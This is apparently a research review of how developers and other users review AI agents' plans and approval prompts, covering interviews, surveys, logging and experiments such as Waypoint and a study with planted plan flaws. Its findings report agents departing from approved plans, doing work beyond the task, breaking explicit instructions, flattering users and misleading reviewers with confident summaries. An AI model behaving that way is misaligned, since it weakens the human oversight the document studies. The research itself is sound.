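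Gemini CLI can log how many plans users execute and how much supervision they choose for the work that follows, according to Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*. Calculating an approval rate also requires the number of plans users saw. The log includes an accept, reject or modify decision for each tool use, and because the agent submits its plan through a tool, rejected plans may appear there. An analyst would have to combine the two records to calculate the rate.

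Claude Code's exported records come closest to what a study of plan review would need. They include each decision to accept or reject and, optionally, how long the agent waited for it, which Anthropic calls "blocked on user" time. This wait can be much longer than the time the user spent reading, but a wait of a few seconds would show that the user did not read an 876-word plan at the prompt.

Users usually explain why they rejected a plan in their next message. Claude Code leaves that text out of its exported records unless a company turns on a setting to include it. This protects privacy, but it means researchers can't tell whether a rejection corrected an error or reflected a change in preference. With the text, they could classify objections by purpose, as Felder and colleagues did for a much smaller group of developers.

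A log can't directly record whether a plan was flawed, because an agent that recognised the flaw would presumably have fixed it, but later events can provide indirect evidence. Abubakar and colleagues suggest comparing changes in the Salesforce repository that had a saved plan with changes that did not, to see how long they took to merge and how often developers undid them. The comparison would have to account for the author and size of each change, and would still be hard to interpret if developers save plans mainly for their riskiest work.

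## What users say about how they review plans

Product records show which button people pressed but not why, so several research teams have asked users directly. Only one of their studies, a set of ten interviews, focuses on plans. The others cover permission prompts, finished code or work with agents in general, so they offer less direct evidence about plan review.

### Ten developers on reviewing plans

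Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people from their own professional networks before building Waypoint. Nine worked at large software companies, and the tenth was a student with some software engineering experience. In video calls of 30 to 45 minutes, the interviewees explained when they asked an agent for a plan, how they inspected it, and what made them revise or reject it.

Six of the ten skimmed plans, capped the time they spent on them or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Four people were in both groups, so seven described at least one of these habits. One of the seven read no more than a page before accepting, about half the average length of the saved plans that Abubakar and colleagues found on GitHub.

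People often accepted a plan they didn't fully understand because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. This may also be why Atlassian's engineers approved plans they would not have written. But this approach can waste time. The developer who stopped reading after a page once skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. That one loss doesn't make the habit a bad one, because the developer also saved time whenever the unread pages contained nothing important.

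Another developer said the agent asked for confirmation so often that they learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan.

Awkward tools may also make correcting a plan so tedious that users approve it despite having objections. One developer had to work with several numbered lists that each restarted at 1, and another with hundreds of lines of text in a terminal. A third gave the agent one chance to revise a plan and then edited it by hand.

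A sample of ten people can show that these habits exist, but not how common they are. Even if six out of ten people in a random sample had a habit, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the researchers drew this sample from their own contacts.

### Reading the plan or reading the code

One of the ten spent under five minutes on a plan but then reviewed every line of the resulting code. Another barely reviewed the code, explaining that "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before", and used the plan to pick out the few core parts worth inspecting.

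The first developer treats the plan as a rough forecast and relies on their own reading of the code. This works as long as they can read all of the code and throw it away if necessary. When the whole approach is wrong, it wastes a lot of work, because the developer finds out only by reading the code after the agent has built everything.

The second developer settles the design while it is still short enough to discuss. This saves the most time when the agent writes more code than anyone can read, but it works only if the agent follows the plan. In the Karakeep case, the agent created a shared module but connected only one place in the program to it. This developer could have seen the module in the plan, found it in the code and missed that the rest of the program did not use it.

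The first would wrongly look like a rubber-stamper in a log of only plan approvals, as would the second in a log of only code reviews.

The interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* suggest that the second strategy is not unusual. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them also from Microsoft. Most were experienced programmers who used agents several times a week. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, which partly explains why the answers fit the four forms of oversight described earlier. Developers set limits in advance by listing things the agent must never delete, or by keeping a file of standing instructions about the project. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. The researchers suspect the tasks were too small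 and quick to need it. Developers talked most about reviewing the result.

Developers who planned jointly with the agent did much more than approve a document. They asked it to justify its choices, such as why it proposed two classes (units of code) where one might do. They also divided large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. One developer, unable to explain an idea in words, wrote the crucial piece of code and gave it to the agent as a guide. Developers did this work partly so that they would have less to review and fix afterwards.

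The hardest part was judging how much detail the agent needed. One developer compared this to planning a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent that takes the request literally writes code for that one stop, whereas a good programmer would add a setting for how long to stop. So a plan can match the user's words and still lead to poor software.

After all this work, five developers in the study judged the agent's output largely by how good the plan seemed. One of them objected to anything they disliked in the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. Another had given up on checking every step because it took too long, and instead settled the requirements, the technical design and a list of tasks that the agent could follow "blindly". By contrast, a developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on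 the developer knowing exactly how the code worked.

### What raises and lowers scrutiny

The developers in Felder and colleagues' interviews planned more carefully for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components, and often skipped the plan for small changes. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found a similar pattern for permission prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 went on to the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Several things affected how closely they looked:

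- **Risk.** 77% checked more carefully when the agent asked to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges.
- **Surprise.** 64% did so when they had not expected the request.
- **Reversibility.** One interviewee, who was wary of letting an agent delete anything, kept backups so that mistakes could be undone. In the survey, 82% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment, where an agent can do less damage.
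- **Repetition.** 34% had become less careful over time.
- **Time and fatigue.** 42% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because they were tired, rushed or had too much to read. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

These answers mostly fit the idea that people save their attention for decisions that matter, but a second survey fits it less well. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems, which could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed, reported doing this more often than other developers for six of the seven kinds. Among people who knew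 of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

The two surveys can both be right. Salerno and colleagues asked people to compare their own behaviour across requests, while Wu and colleagues compared different people. A developer of medical software could approve more requests than average and still slow down for a deletion. They might also work behind safeguards that make any single action less dangerous. Still, people saying they look closely when it matters doesn't mean that those with the most at stake look most closely.

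Developers who were careful at one checkpoint were not clearly more careful at others either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who reads plans closely may therefore still approve commands without close review, or the reverse. Developers gave agents the least freedom in planning: 34% gave them a lot, compared with 53% for testing. This suggests that people want a say in the plan, but it doesn't show that they read the final version the agent submits.

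Cost can also make people accept work they doubt. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly professional developers, then watched 14 developers build a small web application and interviewed them afterwards. One developer accepted code despite doubts because rejecting it would waste the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Rejecting the code wouldn't recover the money already spent, but generating a replacement would cost more. A plan is much shorter than the code it leads to, so this pressure should be weaker when people review plans.

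### "Did it understand me?" and "Will it work?"

Felder and colleagues found that people often checked whether the agent had understood their request, rather than whether its plan would work. Checking for understanding is much easier, because users know what they asked for and can compare it with the plan. Someone who wanted a trash folder for bookmarks can see at once whether the plan lets people restore them, but won't notice that it overlooks the nightly purge job unless they know the job exists.

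One of the ten developers had seen a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. The agent had missed the rule, which was in another team's documentation. Another developer said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Reading such a plan more carefully would not reveal the problem, because the plan leaves out the constraint. The reviewer would have to ask a colleague, or at least find out which sources the agent had consulted.

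Users who read every line can still lack the knowledge to judge it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a developer described shipping a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another said they usually had to trust the model about software libraries they had never used.

The reasons people give for stopping an agent partly fit this pattern. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. The 54% shows that many developers judge the agent's approach as well as its understanding of the task. But these figures include only problems that people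 noticed. If misunderstandings are easier to see than technical flaws, they will rank higher even when they are no more common.

Some developers have found ways to test whether a plan will work instead of trying to predict it. Several developers in Latif and colleagues' study divided the plan into phases and made the agent wait for approval between them. A developer can then try out the first phase before agreeing to the second, so a false assumption does less damage. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees wanted each plan to include tests, expected log messages and instructions for checking the program by hand. With these, a developer who can't tell from the plan whether it will work can find out soon after the agent carries it out.

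### Failures that a plan review might have caught

If people often approve bad plans, some of them should complain about the results. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities concerned with AI agents and language models, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find reports of agents carrying out tasks in ways their users had not expected. It found 6,623 such failures, which it sorted into 23 types. Four of the types bear on plan review:

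| What went wrong | Share of reported failures | Could a plan review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Only if the plan already broke it |
| The agent departed from the expected procedure, such as an approved plan | 11.5% | Usually not, because it happened later |
| The agent did work outside the task | 7.5% | Only if the plan listed the extra work |
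| The plan itself was wrong or needlessly complicated | 1.8% | Yes, if the user could recognise the problem |

Complaints about agents that departed from the expected procedure outnumbered complaints about bad plans by more than six to one. Developers who read the plan instead of the code may therefore miss the more commonly reported problem.

The 1.8% is weak evidence that bad plans are rare, because it is a share of complaints, not of tasks. Someone who corrects a bad plan in two minutes has little reason to post about it, and someone who approves one without noticing the flaw may later blame the code. Mittal and colleagues also left out failures that came purely from a lack of ability, which probably removed many technically unsound plans. Their classifier missed about a third of the failures in a check against human judgments.

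Some bad plans take more knowledge to recognise than others. In one example that Mittal and colleagues based on real posts, a user asked an agent to translate an article by editing the file directly. The agent planned to write several small programs to split up and process the text, and the user could see that this was not what they had asked for. In another post, a user spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, including a new email service for a project that already had one. A user who didn't know about the existing service would probably have approved the new one.

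### What people cannot report

People recognise more types of agent failure than they recall unprompted. In a second study, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had not worked as expected. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 types. The participants then read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Every type was familiar to at least one person. For instance, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery and apology recognised it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a type of failure was unrelated to how often they recognised it.

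Open questions like those in the Waypoint interviews therefore probably miss many lapses. Scenarios risk overcounting lapses, since a vivid story can persuade people that something similar once happened to them.

Answers also depend on the wording of the question. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. In the same survey, 73% claimed a full understanding of what agents do, whereas almost half of the 18 people interviewed described only a partial understanding or none. The interviewees were different people from the survey respondents, but the form of the study may also matter, because ticking a box marked "full understanding" is easier than explaining an agent's behaviour to an interviewer for half an hour.

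People who admit to careless review are more believable than people who claim to be careful, because they have less reason to lie. In Latif and colleagues' survey, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of the agent's code before running it. Another 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. 99% said they had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully also reported fewer such bugs. Careful reading may well have helped them, but people who think of themselves as careful may also be less likely to remember their mistakes.

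Some people realise only afterwards that they reviewed something carelessly. One respondent described approving a change after a skim because the agent had explained it so confidently, with a tidy list of the problems it claimed to have handled. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," they wrote. This is direct testimony that fluent text can mislead a reviewer, though it concerns finished code rather than a plan. The respondent could report it only because they had worked out what happened.

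Developers can say how many plans they skimmed and which of them caused trouble, but not how many flawed plans they approved, because they don't know about the flaws they haven't found. Those undiscovered flaws may also be the more serious ones. Across the 23 types of failure in Mittal and colleagues' study, the types that participants rated as more severe were also rated as harder to notice.

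## What developers do when observed reviewing plans

After their interviews, Felder and colleagues watched 16 developers review plans for two features each, one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other in Waypoint, the researchers' own review tool. This let the researchers count the changes developers asked the agent to make, instead of relying on developers' memories.

### The Waypoint experiment

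One feature was the trash folder for Karakeep. The other would let users arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand and pin some to the top. Half the developers used Claude Code for both features and half used Codex, and the researchers varied which feature and which tool came first. Developers worked on each plan until they believed the agent could carry it out reliably on its own. They could open the code, run the application and take as long as they liked.

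An ordinary plan mode presents the plan as text in a conversation. With Waypoint, the agent has to set out certain parts of the plan as separate items:

- Assumptions, each with the evidence for it, such as a file in the code. If there is no evidence, the agent must name a later test or state what happens if the assumption is false.
- Decisions that are new or depart from convention, with the reason for each and the alternatives the agent rejected.
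- Acceptance tests at the end of each phase. The agent can run some of these itself, but a person has to judge others, such as whether a page looks right.

Developers can comment on any of these items, and the finer technical detail stays hidden until they open it. An assumption or decision stands unless the developer rejects it. Asking developers to confirm each one could have encouraged the rubber-stamping that the tool was meant to prevent.

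The developers knew that researchers were recording them and had been told to get the plan right, so they were probably more careful than they would be at work. But none of them had seen Karakeep's code before, and 14 of the 16 had five years' experience or less. Developers reviewing plans for their own code might find more to correct.

### Longer reviews, but no more revisions

Once the first plan appeared, reviewing and revising it took an average of 8.2 minutes in ordinary plan mode and 18.0 minutes with Waypoint. Fourteen of the 16 developers took longer with Waypoint. These times include the minutes the agent spent rewriting the plan.

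Developers asked for 21 rounds of revision in each condition, or about 1.3 per plan, so the extra time with Waypoint came from longer rounds. The longer rounds may reflect closer reading, more comments, slower rewriting by the agent, or a combination of these.

In ordinary plan mode, the agents submitted 39 versions of the 16 plans. Developers asked for changes to 21 versions and accepted 16, and the agents corrected the other two without being asked. Every session ended with an accepted plan, but developers sent back 54% of the versions, more than the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject.

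### What the developers asked for

Felder and colleagues counted 32 interventions in ordinary plan mode and 67 with Waypoint. A chat message often contained several requests, whereas a Waypoint comment usually contained one, so they then counted each request, question and approval separately. This narrowed the gap, with 54 in plan mode and 83 with Waypoint.

| What the developer did | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
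|---|---|---|
| Asked for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrected or added software behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Constrained how the agent would build it | 7 | 6 |
| Asked a question | 11 | 17 |
| Asked for more detail | 3 | 8 |
| Asked for changes to the plan's structure or form | 12 | 7 |
| Directed the agent's process or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Approved a particular part | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

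In ordinary plan mode, 37% of the interventions were about the plan's form or how the session was run, compared with 11% in Waypoint. This suggests that a clearer format saves people the effort of making the plan readable.

The total of 83 probably overstates how much more scrutiny the Waypoint plans received. Eight of the interventions were approvals, and developers may have requested more tests partly because the tool lists tests under every phase and makes it easy to add more. The two rows on software behaviour and how to build it give the most direct evidence of correction. They add up to 14 requests in ordinary plan mode and 21 with Waypoint, or roughly one per plan in either case.

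Even these requests did not all correct mistakes. The developer who asked for a 30-day limit on the trash was stating a preference about something the original task had left open. The researchers did not plant flaws in the plans or grade them, so the experiment can't measure what share of flaws the developers caught or how many of their changes were false corrections.

In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer accepted a plan without any request, question or comment that the researchers could code, even though the study was about plan review. Some may have rubber-stamped the plan, but others may have read it and found nothing to change.

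Developers rarely rewrote the plan themselves. Waypoint let them edit it directly, but they made only two such edits, compared with 56 comments asking the agent to change or explain something. Asking the agent is sensible because a change to one step may require changes to several others, and the agent can make them all. A product that logs only direct edits would therefore miss nearly all of the corrections. The agents left only two of the requested plan changes out of the accepted versions, both in ordinary plan mode.

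### More confidence, but no better quiz scores

After each session, the developers rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages included:

| Statement, in brief | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| I had control | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| I could judge the plan's assumptions | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| I trust the planning tool | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| I would let the agent carry out this plan without further changes | 3.38 | 3.88 |

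They also took a three-question quiz from memory. Two questions were about how Karakeep's code works, and the third was about how their own plan met a particular requirement. Scores did not differ significantly between the tools. The developers also rated how well they understood what the plan would change and why, and whether they could explain it to a colleague. Those ratings did not differ significantly either. But when asked to choose, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

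Waypoint may have made people more confident without helping them understand the plan. A plan with evidence beside each assumption and a checklist under each phase looks rigorous, and people may trust that appearance as they trust fluent prose. But their confidence could also have been justified, because the developers had asked for more tests, and a test can catch a mistake that the person who requested it would have missed. Felder and colleagues lean towards this second view, arguing that users don't need to understand the whole codebase as long as they can judge the scope, assumptions and evidence of the plan they approve.

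The quiz is too weak to settle the matter. With three questions and 16 people, it could have detected only a large difference, and two of the questions tested knowledge of the code more than of the plan. A better test would have given people flawed plans as well as sound ones. Their trust would be better calibrated if Waypoint made them more willing to approve sound plans and more cautious about flawed ones, but Waypoint would be dangerous if it made them more willing to approve both.

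The results for trust (p = 0.029) and for letting the agent proceed (p = 0.035) are less certain than the result for control (p = 0.004). The researchers tested at least two dozen statements one by one, and about one test in 20 will produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance when there is no real difference. The developers may also have guessed who built Waypoint and rated it generously.

Agreeing to let the agent proceed also had no consequences for the developers, because they never saw the resulting code and would not have to maintain it. In their own work, they might choose a tool to suit the task. Fourteen of the 16 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, but one developer would still use the faster ordinary mode for a small bug fix.

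### From accepted plan to code

The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human help. They checked whether the results met 51 of the developers' requests, leaving out questions, approvals and changes of wording. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests from the Waypoint plans (94%) and 11 of 18 from the ordinary plans (61%).

Most of that gap concerned testing and working methods. Six of the seven requests that agents failed to fulfil in the ordinary plans were for tests, a final check or delivery in stages. One developer asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the original task, and the accepted plan included this request, but the agent never made the comparison. The seventh request was for the shared module, which the agent built but barely used.

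Waypoint tells the agent to run each acceptance test during implementation and record the result, which the ordinary plan modes in this experiment did not do. The better record may therefore come from these instructions and have little to do with how carefully people reviewed the plan. Excluding requests about testing and working methods, agents failed to fulfil one request from the ordinary plans and two from the Waypoint plans. In one of the Waypoint failures, the agent wrote the server code for restoring bookmarks but left out the part of the interface that users needed to restore them.

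Reviewing the plans made no difference to whether the software passed the researchers' tests. All 32 implementations passed every test of the task's requirements, and so did 16 further runs in which the agent had no plan. This suggests that the agents already understood the main requirements, so developers may have made few corrections because there was little to correct.

The tests were too easy to show whether review improved the software in other ways. They covered the database and server functions but not the interface, so one implementation from an ordinary plan passed them all even though the agent had stopped before building the planned web and mobile screens. The tests also checked only the original requirements, not what developers had added, so an agent without a plan could pass every test without being told that someone wanted a 30-day limit.

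Other measures favoured Waypoint, at a higher cost:

| Result across 16 runs | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of test cases added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Runs that broke an existing test | 2 | 0 |
| Runs that passed type checking, an automatic check for mismatched data | 13 | 15 |
| Average implementation time | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average implementation cost | $3.29 | $4.15 |

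The extra test cases fit with what the developers had asked for, but Waypoint's instructions to the agent would have encouraged extra tests anyway. The differences in broken tests and type checking are two runs each.

### How often people changed plans in other studies

Spreadsheet users also left most plans unchanged. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a plan mode for Microsoft Excel with 24 people in February 2026. The plans were short enough to read easily, with at most seven one-sentence steps. Only ten people changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, though fourteen praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps.

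The number is low partly because people had already shaped the plan by answering the agent's questions. They answered 88 of its 99 questions before seeing a plan. Each person expressed an average of 4.1 requirements in those answers and only 0.7 in response to the plan. Someone who has told the agent which expenses to include in a budget has less to add when the plan arrives. But Kumar and colleagues also see a risk of automation bias. If people answer whatever the agent asks and then accept its plan, the agent decides which questions matter.

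People inspect plans more actively when repairing them is the task. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 volunteers at an industry research lab received plans that could contain errors and had to revise them to reach a correct answer. Ten preferred to inspect and clean up the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. As the sessions went on, participants grew tired and began to accept plausible intermediate results without checking them. Theories of habituation and complacency predict a similar decline, but the evidence here is the researchers' observation of sessions lasting up to 171 minutes, not a measured rate of errors caught.

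But frequent editing does not guarantee a correct result. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. Twelve people used it to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and work out the savings from annual aquarium passes at the same time. Seven edited a plan before the agent started, usually to add a preference, and ten changed something while it was running. The agent did not always apply the changes. One participant said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them.

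*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) appears to report results from the same sessions. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipes and ten of twelve at the aquarium passes. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled far enough down the page. Nobody could have seen this mistake in the plan, because the agent made it while carrying the plan out.

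Two earlier studies used models that are now well out of date, so their results are better evidence of people's habits than of the quality of current plans. In the lab sessions for *Cocoa* (2024), held between October and December 2024, 16 researchers used an agent to explore questions from their own projects. Of the 86 steps in their plans, they edited 28 (33%), reassigned 15 between themselves and the agent, added 12 and deleted four. There were about five steps per person, so if the edits were spread evenly, almost everyone changed at least one.

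The *Cocoa* participants gave most steps to the agent during the lab sessions. One said there was too little time to do otherwise, and others wanted to see what the agent could do. When seven of them used the tool for a week on their own research, they kept more steps for themselves, especially those that involved strategic decisions or close reading. The developers in the Waypoint experiment were also using a new tool, and planning features for someone else's software. They might have taken a larger part in planning software they would have to maintain.

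People can miss errors even when they know that finding them is their job. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) tested 18 experienced data analysts on tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. The analysts used two tools with editable assumptions and steps, and an ordinary chat tool for comparison. In 31 of 108 attempts (29%), they said they had finished while errors remained. This happened 13 times with the chat tool and 10 and 8 times with the two editable tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants still felt more in control with the editable tools.

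The researchers did not report how often people edited the steps, but many participants preferred to see a result before correcting anything, which might make them less likely to edit. Some ran the plan to find out how the AI would handle a particular calculation, because the plan did not explain it. One expected errors in the code even when the plan looked reasonable.

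## Whether people notice errors planted in plans

In most of these observed sessions, nobody knew how many flaws the plans contained, so the share that people missed is unknown. Ghosh and colleagues solved this problem by planting errors in AI-written plans and counting how many of them people noticed. Theirs appears to be the only experiment to do this. Other researchers have measured trust in plans with natural flaws, or planted dangerous commands instead.

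The 214 participants reviewed a plan and a finished draft for each of five writing tasks. Most also had to answer short questions about the plan, which the researchers hoped would make them more critical. Participants who got no questions probably missed more than half of the flaws. One type of question worked better than another, but the evidence conflicts on whether it worked better than asking no questions.

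### Forcing functions

A forcing function is a step in the interface that makes users think about something before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied forcing functions to AI advice. These designs can make users wait before they see the AI's answer, hide it until they ask for it, or have them record their own answer first. People often accept an AI's suggestion when it is wrong, and adding an explanation doesn't seem to help. Buçinca and colleagues argued that people rarely think through each suggestion and instead form rules of thumb about when to follow the AI. They recruited about 200 people online to test forcing functions, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting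 AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*.

The forcing functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating. People who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most, according to Pattern Playground's online design guide *Cognitive forcing functions*. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance and listed forcing functions among the emerging remedies. Welzel and Vincent (2026) say that these and similar designs have had some success but often make systems harder to use.

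In most of this research, people judged a single suggestion. Reviewing a plan requires judging whether a whole approach suits the task, so Ghosh and colleagues designed forcing functions specifically for plans.

### A flawed plan for a report on app reviews

In one of the five tasks, the participant plays a researcher who must tell an app's design team what users think of the app. A file contains more than 80 short reviews. Many are complaints: reminders disappear, notes take hours to reach a user's other devices, and the app crashes when it loads shared files. The participant clicks "AI Assist Me" and sees a plan with six steps, in essence:

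1. Sort the reviews by theme.
2. Find the complaints and praise that come up most often.
3. Group them into broader categories, such as performance and design.
4. Choose quotes to support each point.
5. "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements."
6. Combine the findings into a short, coherent account.

Step 5 is the planted flaw. It sounds like ordinary business advice, but an AI that follows it will play down the complaints to the people who could fix them. The draft that comes with the plan praises the app's design, speed and syncing for 521 words and mentions the complaints only as "minor friction points".

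Two other plans had planted flaws of different types:

| Task | Type of flaw | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report on app reviews | Wrong step | The plan stressed the positives although many reviews were negative |
| Summary of a city council meeting for the mayor | Missing step | The request asked for action items, but no step covered them |
| Summary of a news article for the Anne Frank House | Irrelevant steps | The museum wanted the new findings, but two steps added themes and Anne Frank's emotional resilience |

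The remaining plans, for a library notice and an essay on importing prescription drugs, had no planted flaw. Ghosh and colleagues also defined a fourth type of flaw, steps in the wrong order, but did not use it.

All the participants had what they needed to find the flaws by comparing the plan with the request and the source text. None of the flaws depended on outside knowledge, unlike the overlooked purge job in the bookmark example. The plans were also only six one-line steps, which take far less effort to read than the coding plans that developers saved on GitHub.

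### Four versions of the review

After seeing the plan and the draft, every participant rated how well they understood the plan and how close the work was to being ready. The next step depended on their group:

- The control group (60 people) clicked a button marked "Proceed".
- The assumptions group (45 people) opened at least one step of the plan and selected the assumptions behind it from a short list, or wrote their own.
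- The what-if group (50 people) chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The last group (59 people) answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.

The questions had no right answers. Ghosh and colleagues based them on two skills from a psychological theory of critical thinking: finding the premises of an argument, and testing a hypothesis by imagining alternatives. Everyone then rated the work's readiness again and wrote feedback on how to improve it, or "No feedback" if they had none. The researchers said they would judge the feedback on its correctness and quality, and offered a bonus for good feedback.

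### How the researchers scored the feedback

The researchers scored written feedback on a flawed plan as accurate if it identified the flaw. For the app reviews, "The report ignores the complaints about syncing" would be accurate, but "make it shorter" would not. Feedback on a sound plan was accurate if it identified no flaws.

They also sorted mistakes into overreliance (accepting a flawed plan or draft) and underreliance (rejecting a sound one). The overreliance rate is roughly 100% minus the catch rate, though rejecting a flawed plan for an unrelated reason would count as neither overreliance nor a catch. The underreliance rate is the rate of false corrections.

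Scoring only against planted flaws can also penalise careful readers. The draft about the council meeting describes the vote as unanimous, a detail that isn't in the transcript. Someone who caught this but overlooked the missing action items would presumably have counted as inaccurate. The essay on drug imports, which the researchers treated as sound, leaves out Canada's concern about drug shortages, which is in the fact file. A participant who objected to the omission could have counted as underreliant for making a reasonable point. A persuasive essay doesn't have to present every counterargument, but this essay would be stronger if it answered that concern.

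### Which differences were significant

Across all five tasks, the assumptions group gave accurate feedback most often, followed by the group with both sets of questions, the control group and the what-if group. Only the difference between the assumptions and what-if groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance rate and the what-if group the highest, and the evidence for this difference was stronger (p = 0.008). The control group had the highest rate of false corrections, but the groups did not differ significantly on that measure.

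Ghosh and colleagues chart the overreliance rates but do not give the percentages in their text. The size of the gap between the assumptions and what-if groups follows approximately from Cramér's V, a measure of the strength of a relationship, which they report as 0.19. For two groups of nearly equal size,

gap ≈ 2 × V × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of flaws that the two groups missed overall. The gap is 19 percentage points if they missed half of the flaws, and 15 if they missed 20% or 80%. A difference of this size would matter in practice.

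However, that difference is between two forcing functions. The control group's accuracy fell between theirs, so the what-if questions may have distracted people from the flaws as much as the assumptions questions helped. Neither group differed significantly from the control group on accuracy or overreliance, but the groups were too small to detect a modest effect. With groups of 45 and 60 people, even a ten-point difference in catch rate would probably not have been statistically significant.

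These tests also treat each person's answers as if they came from different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

### A regression that appears to run backwards

To deal with repeated answers from the same person, the researchers also fitted a regression, a statistical model that accounted for the task, the participant and traits such as open-mindedness. The appendix reports these estimates as accuracy rates, and they reverse the order of the raw results:

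| Group | "Accuracy" in the appendix | Accuracy if the model predicts mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

If the figures are taken literally, the assumptions questions made people much less accurate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, which gives 0.33 ÷ 0.67 = 0.49 for the assumptions group and 0.52 ÷ 0.48 = 1.08 for the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.45, the odds ratio that Ghosh and colleagues report.

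They most likely coded mistakes as 1 and accurate answers as 0, then labelled the result as accuracy. When the figures are reversed, their order matches that of the raw results exactly. The regression also shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, but in the raw results they did worse. In the appendix, the researchers interpret the 33% as a sign that the assumptions questions made people less likely to judge incorrectly, which makes sense only if the figure is an error rate.

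Reversing the coding also explains another odd result. The paper reports that people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking gave less accurate feedback, but with the coding reversed, their feedback was more accurate. They also changed their readiness ratings less often during the review, perhaps because they had already judged the plan carefully the first time.

The control group's estimated accuracy is 48% across all five tasks. Since people did worse on flawed plans than on sound ones, the control group probably caught fewer than half of the planted flaws. Someone who wrote "No feedback" every time would have been accurate on two of the five tasks, or 40%. This comparison is rough because the 48% is a statistical estimate, not a count of accurate answers.

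The appendix also gives conflicting p-values for whether the assumptions questions beat having no questions. One is 0.002, and the other is 0.33 after a correction for multiple comparisons, which should raise 0.002 only to about 0.01. The gap between the assumptions group and the group with both sets of questions is only half as large, yet its p-value is given as 0.06. A p-value of 0.33 would fit this smaller gap better, so the researchers may have switched the labels. If they did, the regression supports the assumptions questions over no questions, even though the raw comparison does not.

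### Hints in the assumptions questions

The assumptions questions may have helped by hinting at the flaw. When participants opened step 5 of the plan for the app reviews, they had to consider whether it assumed that keeping up the team's confidence mattered most or that a balanced account would be more persuasive. Those choices nearly reveal what is wrong with the step. In the council task, one option for the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", which mentions what the plan left out.

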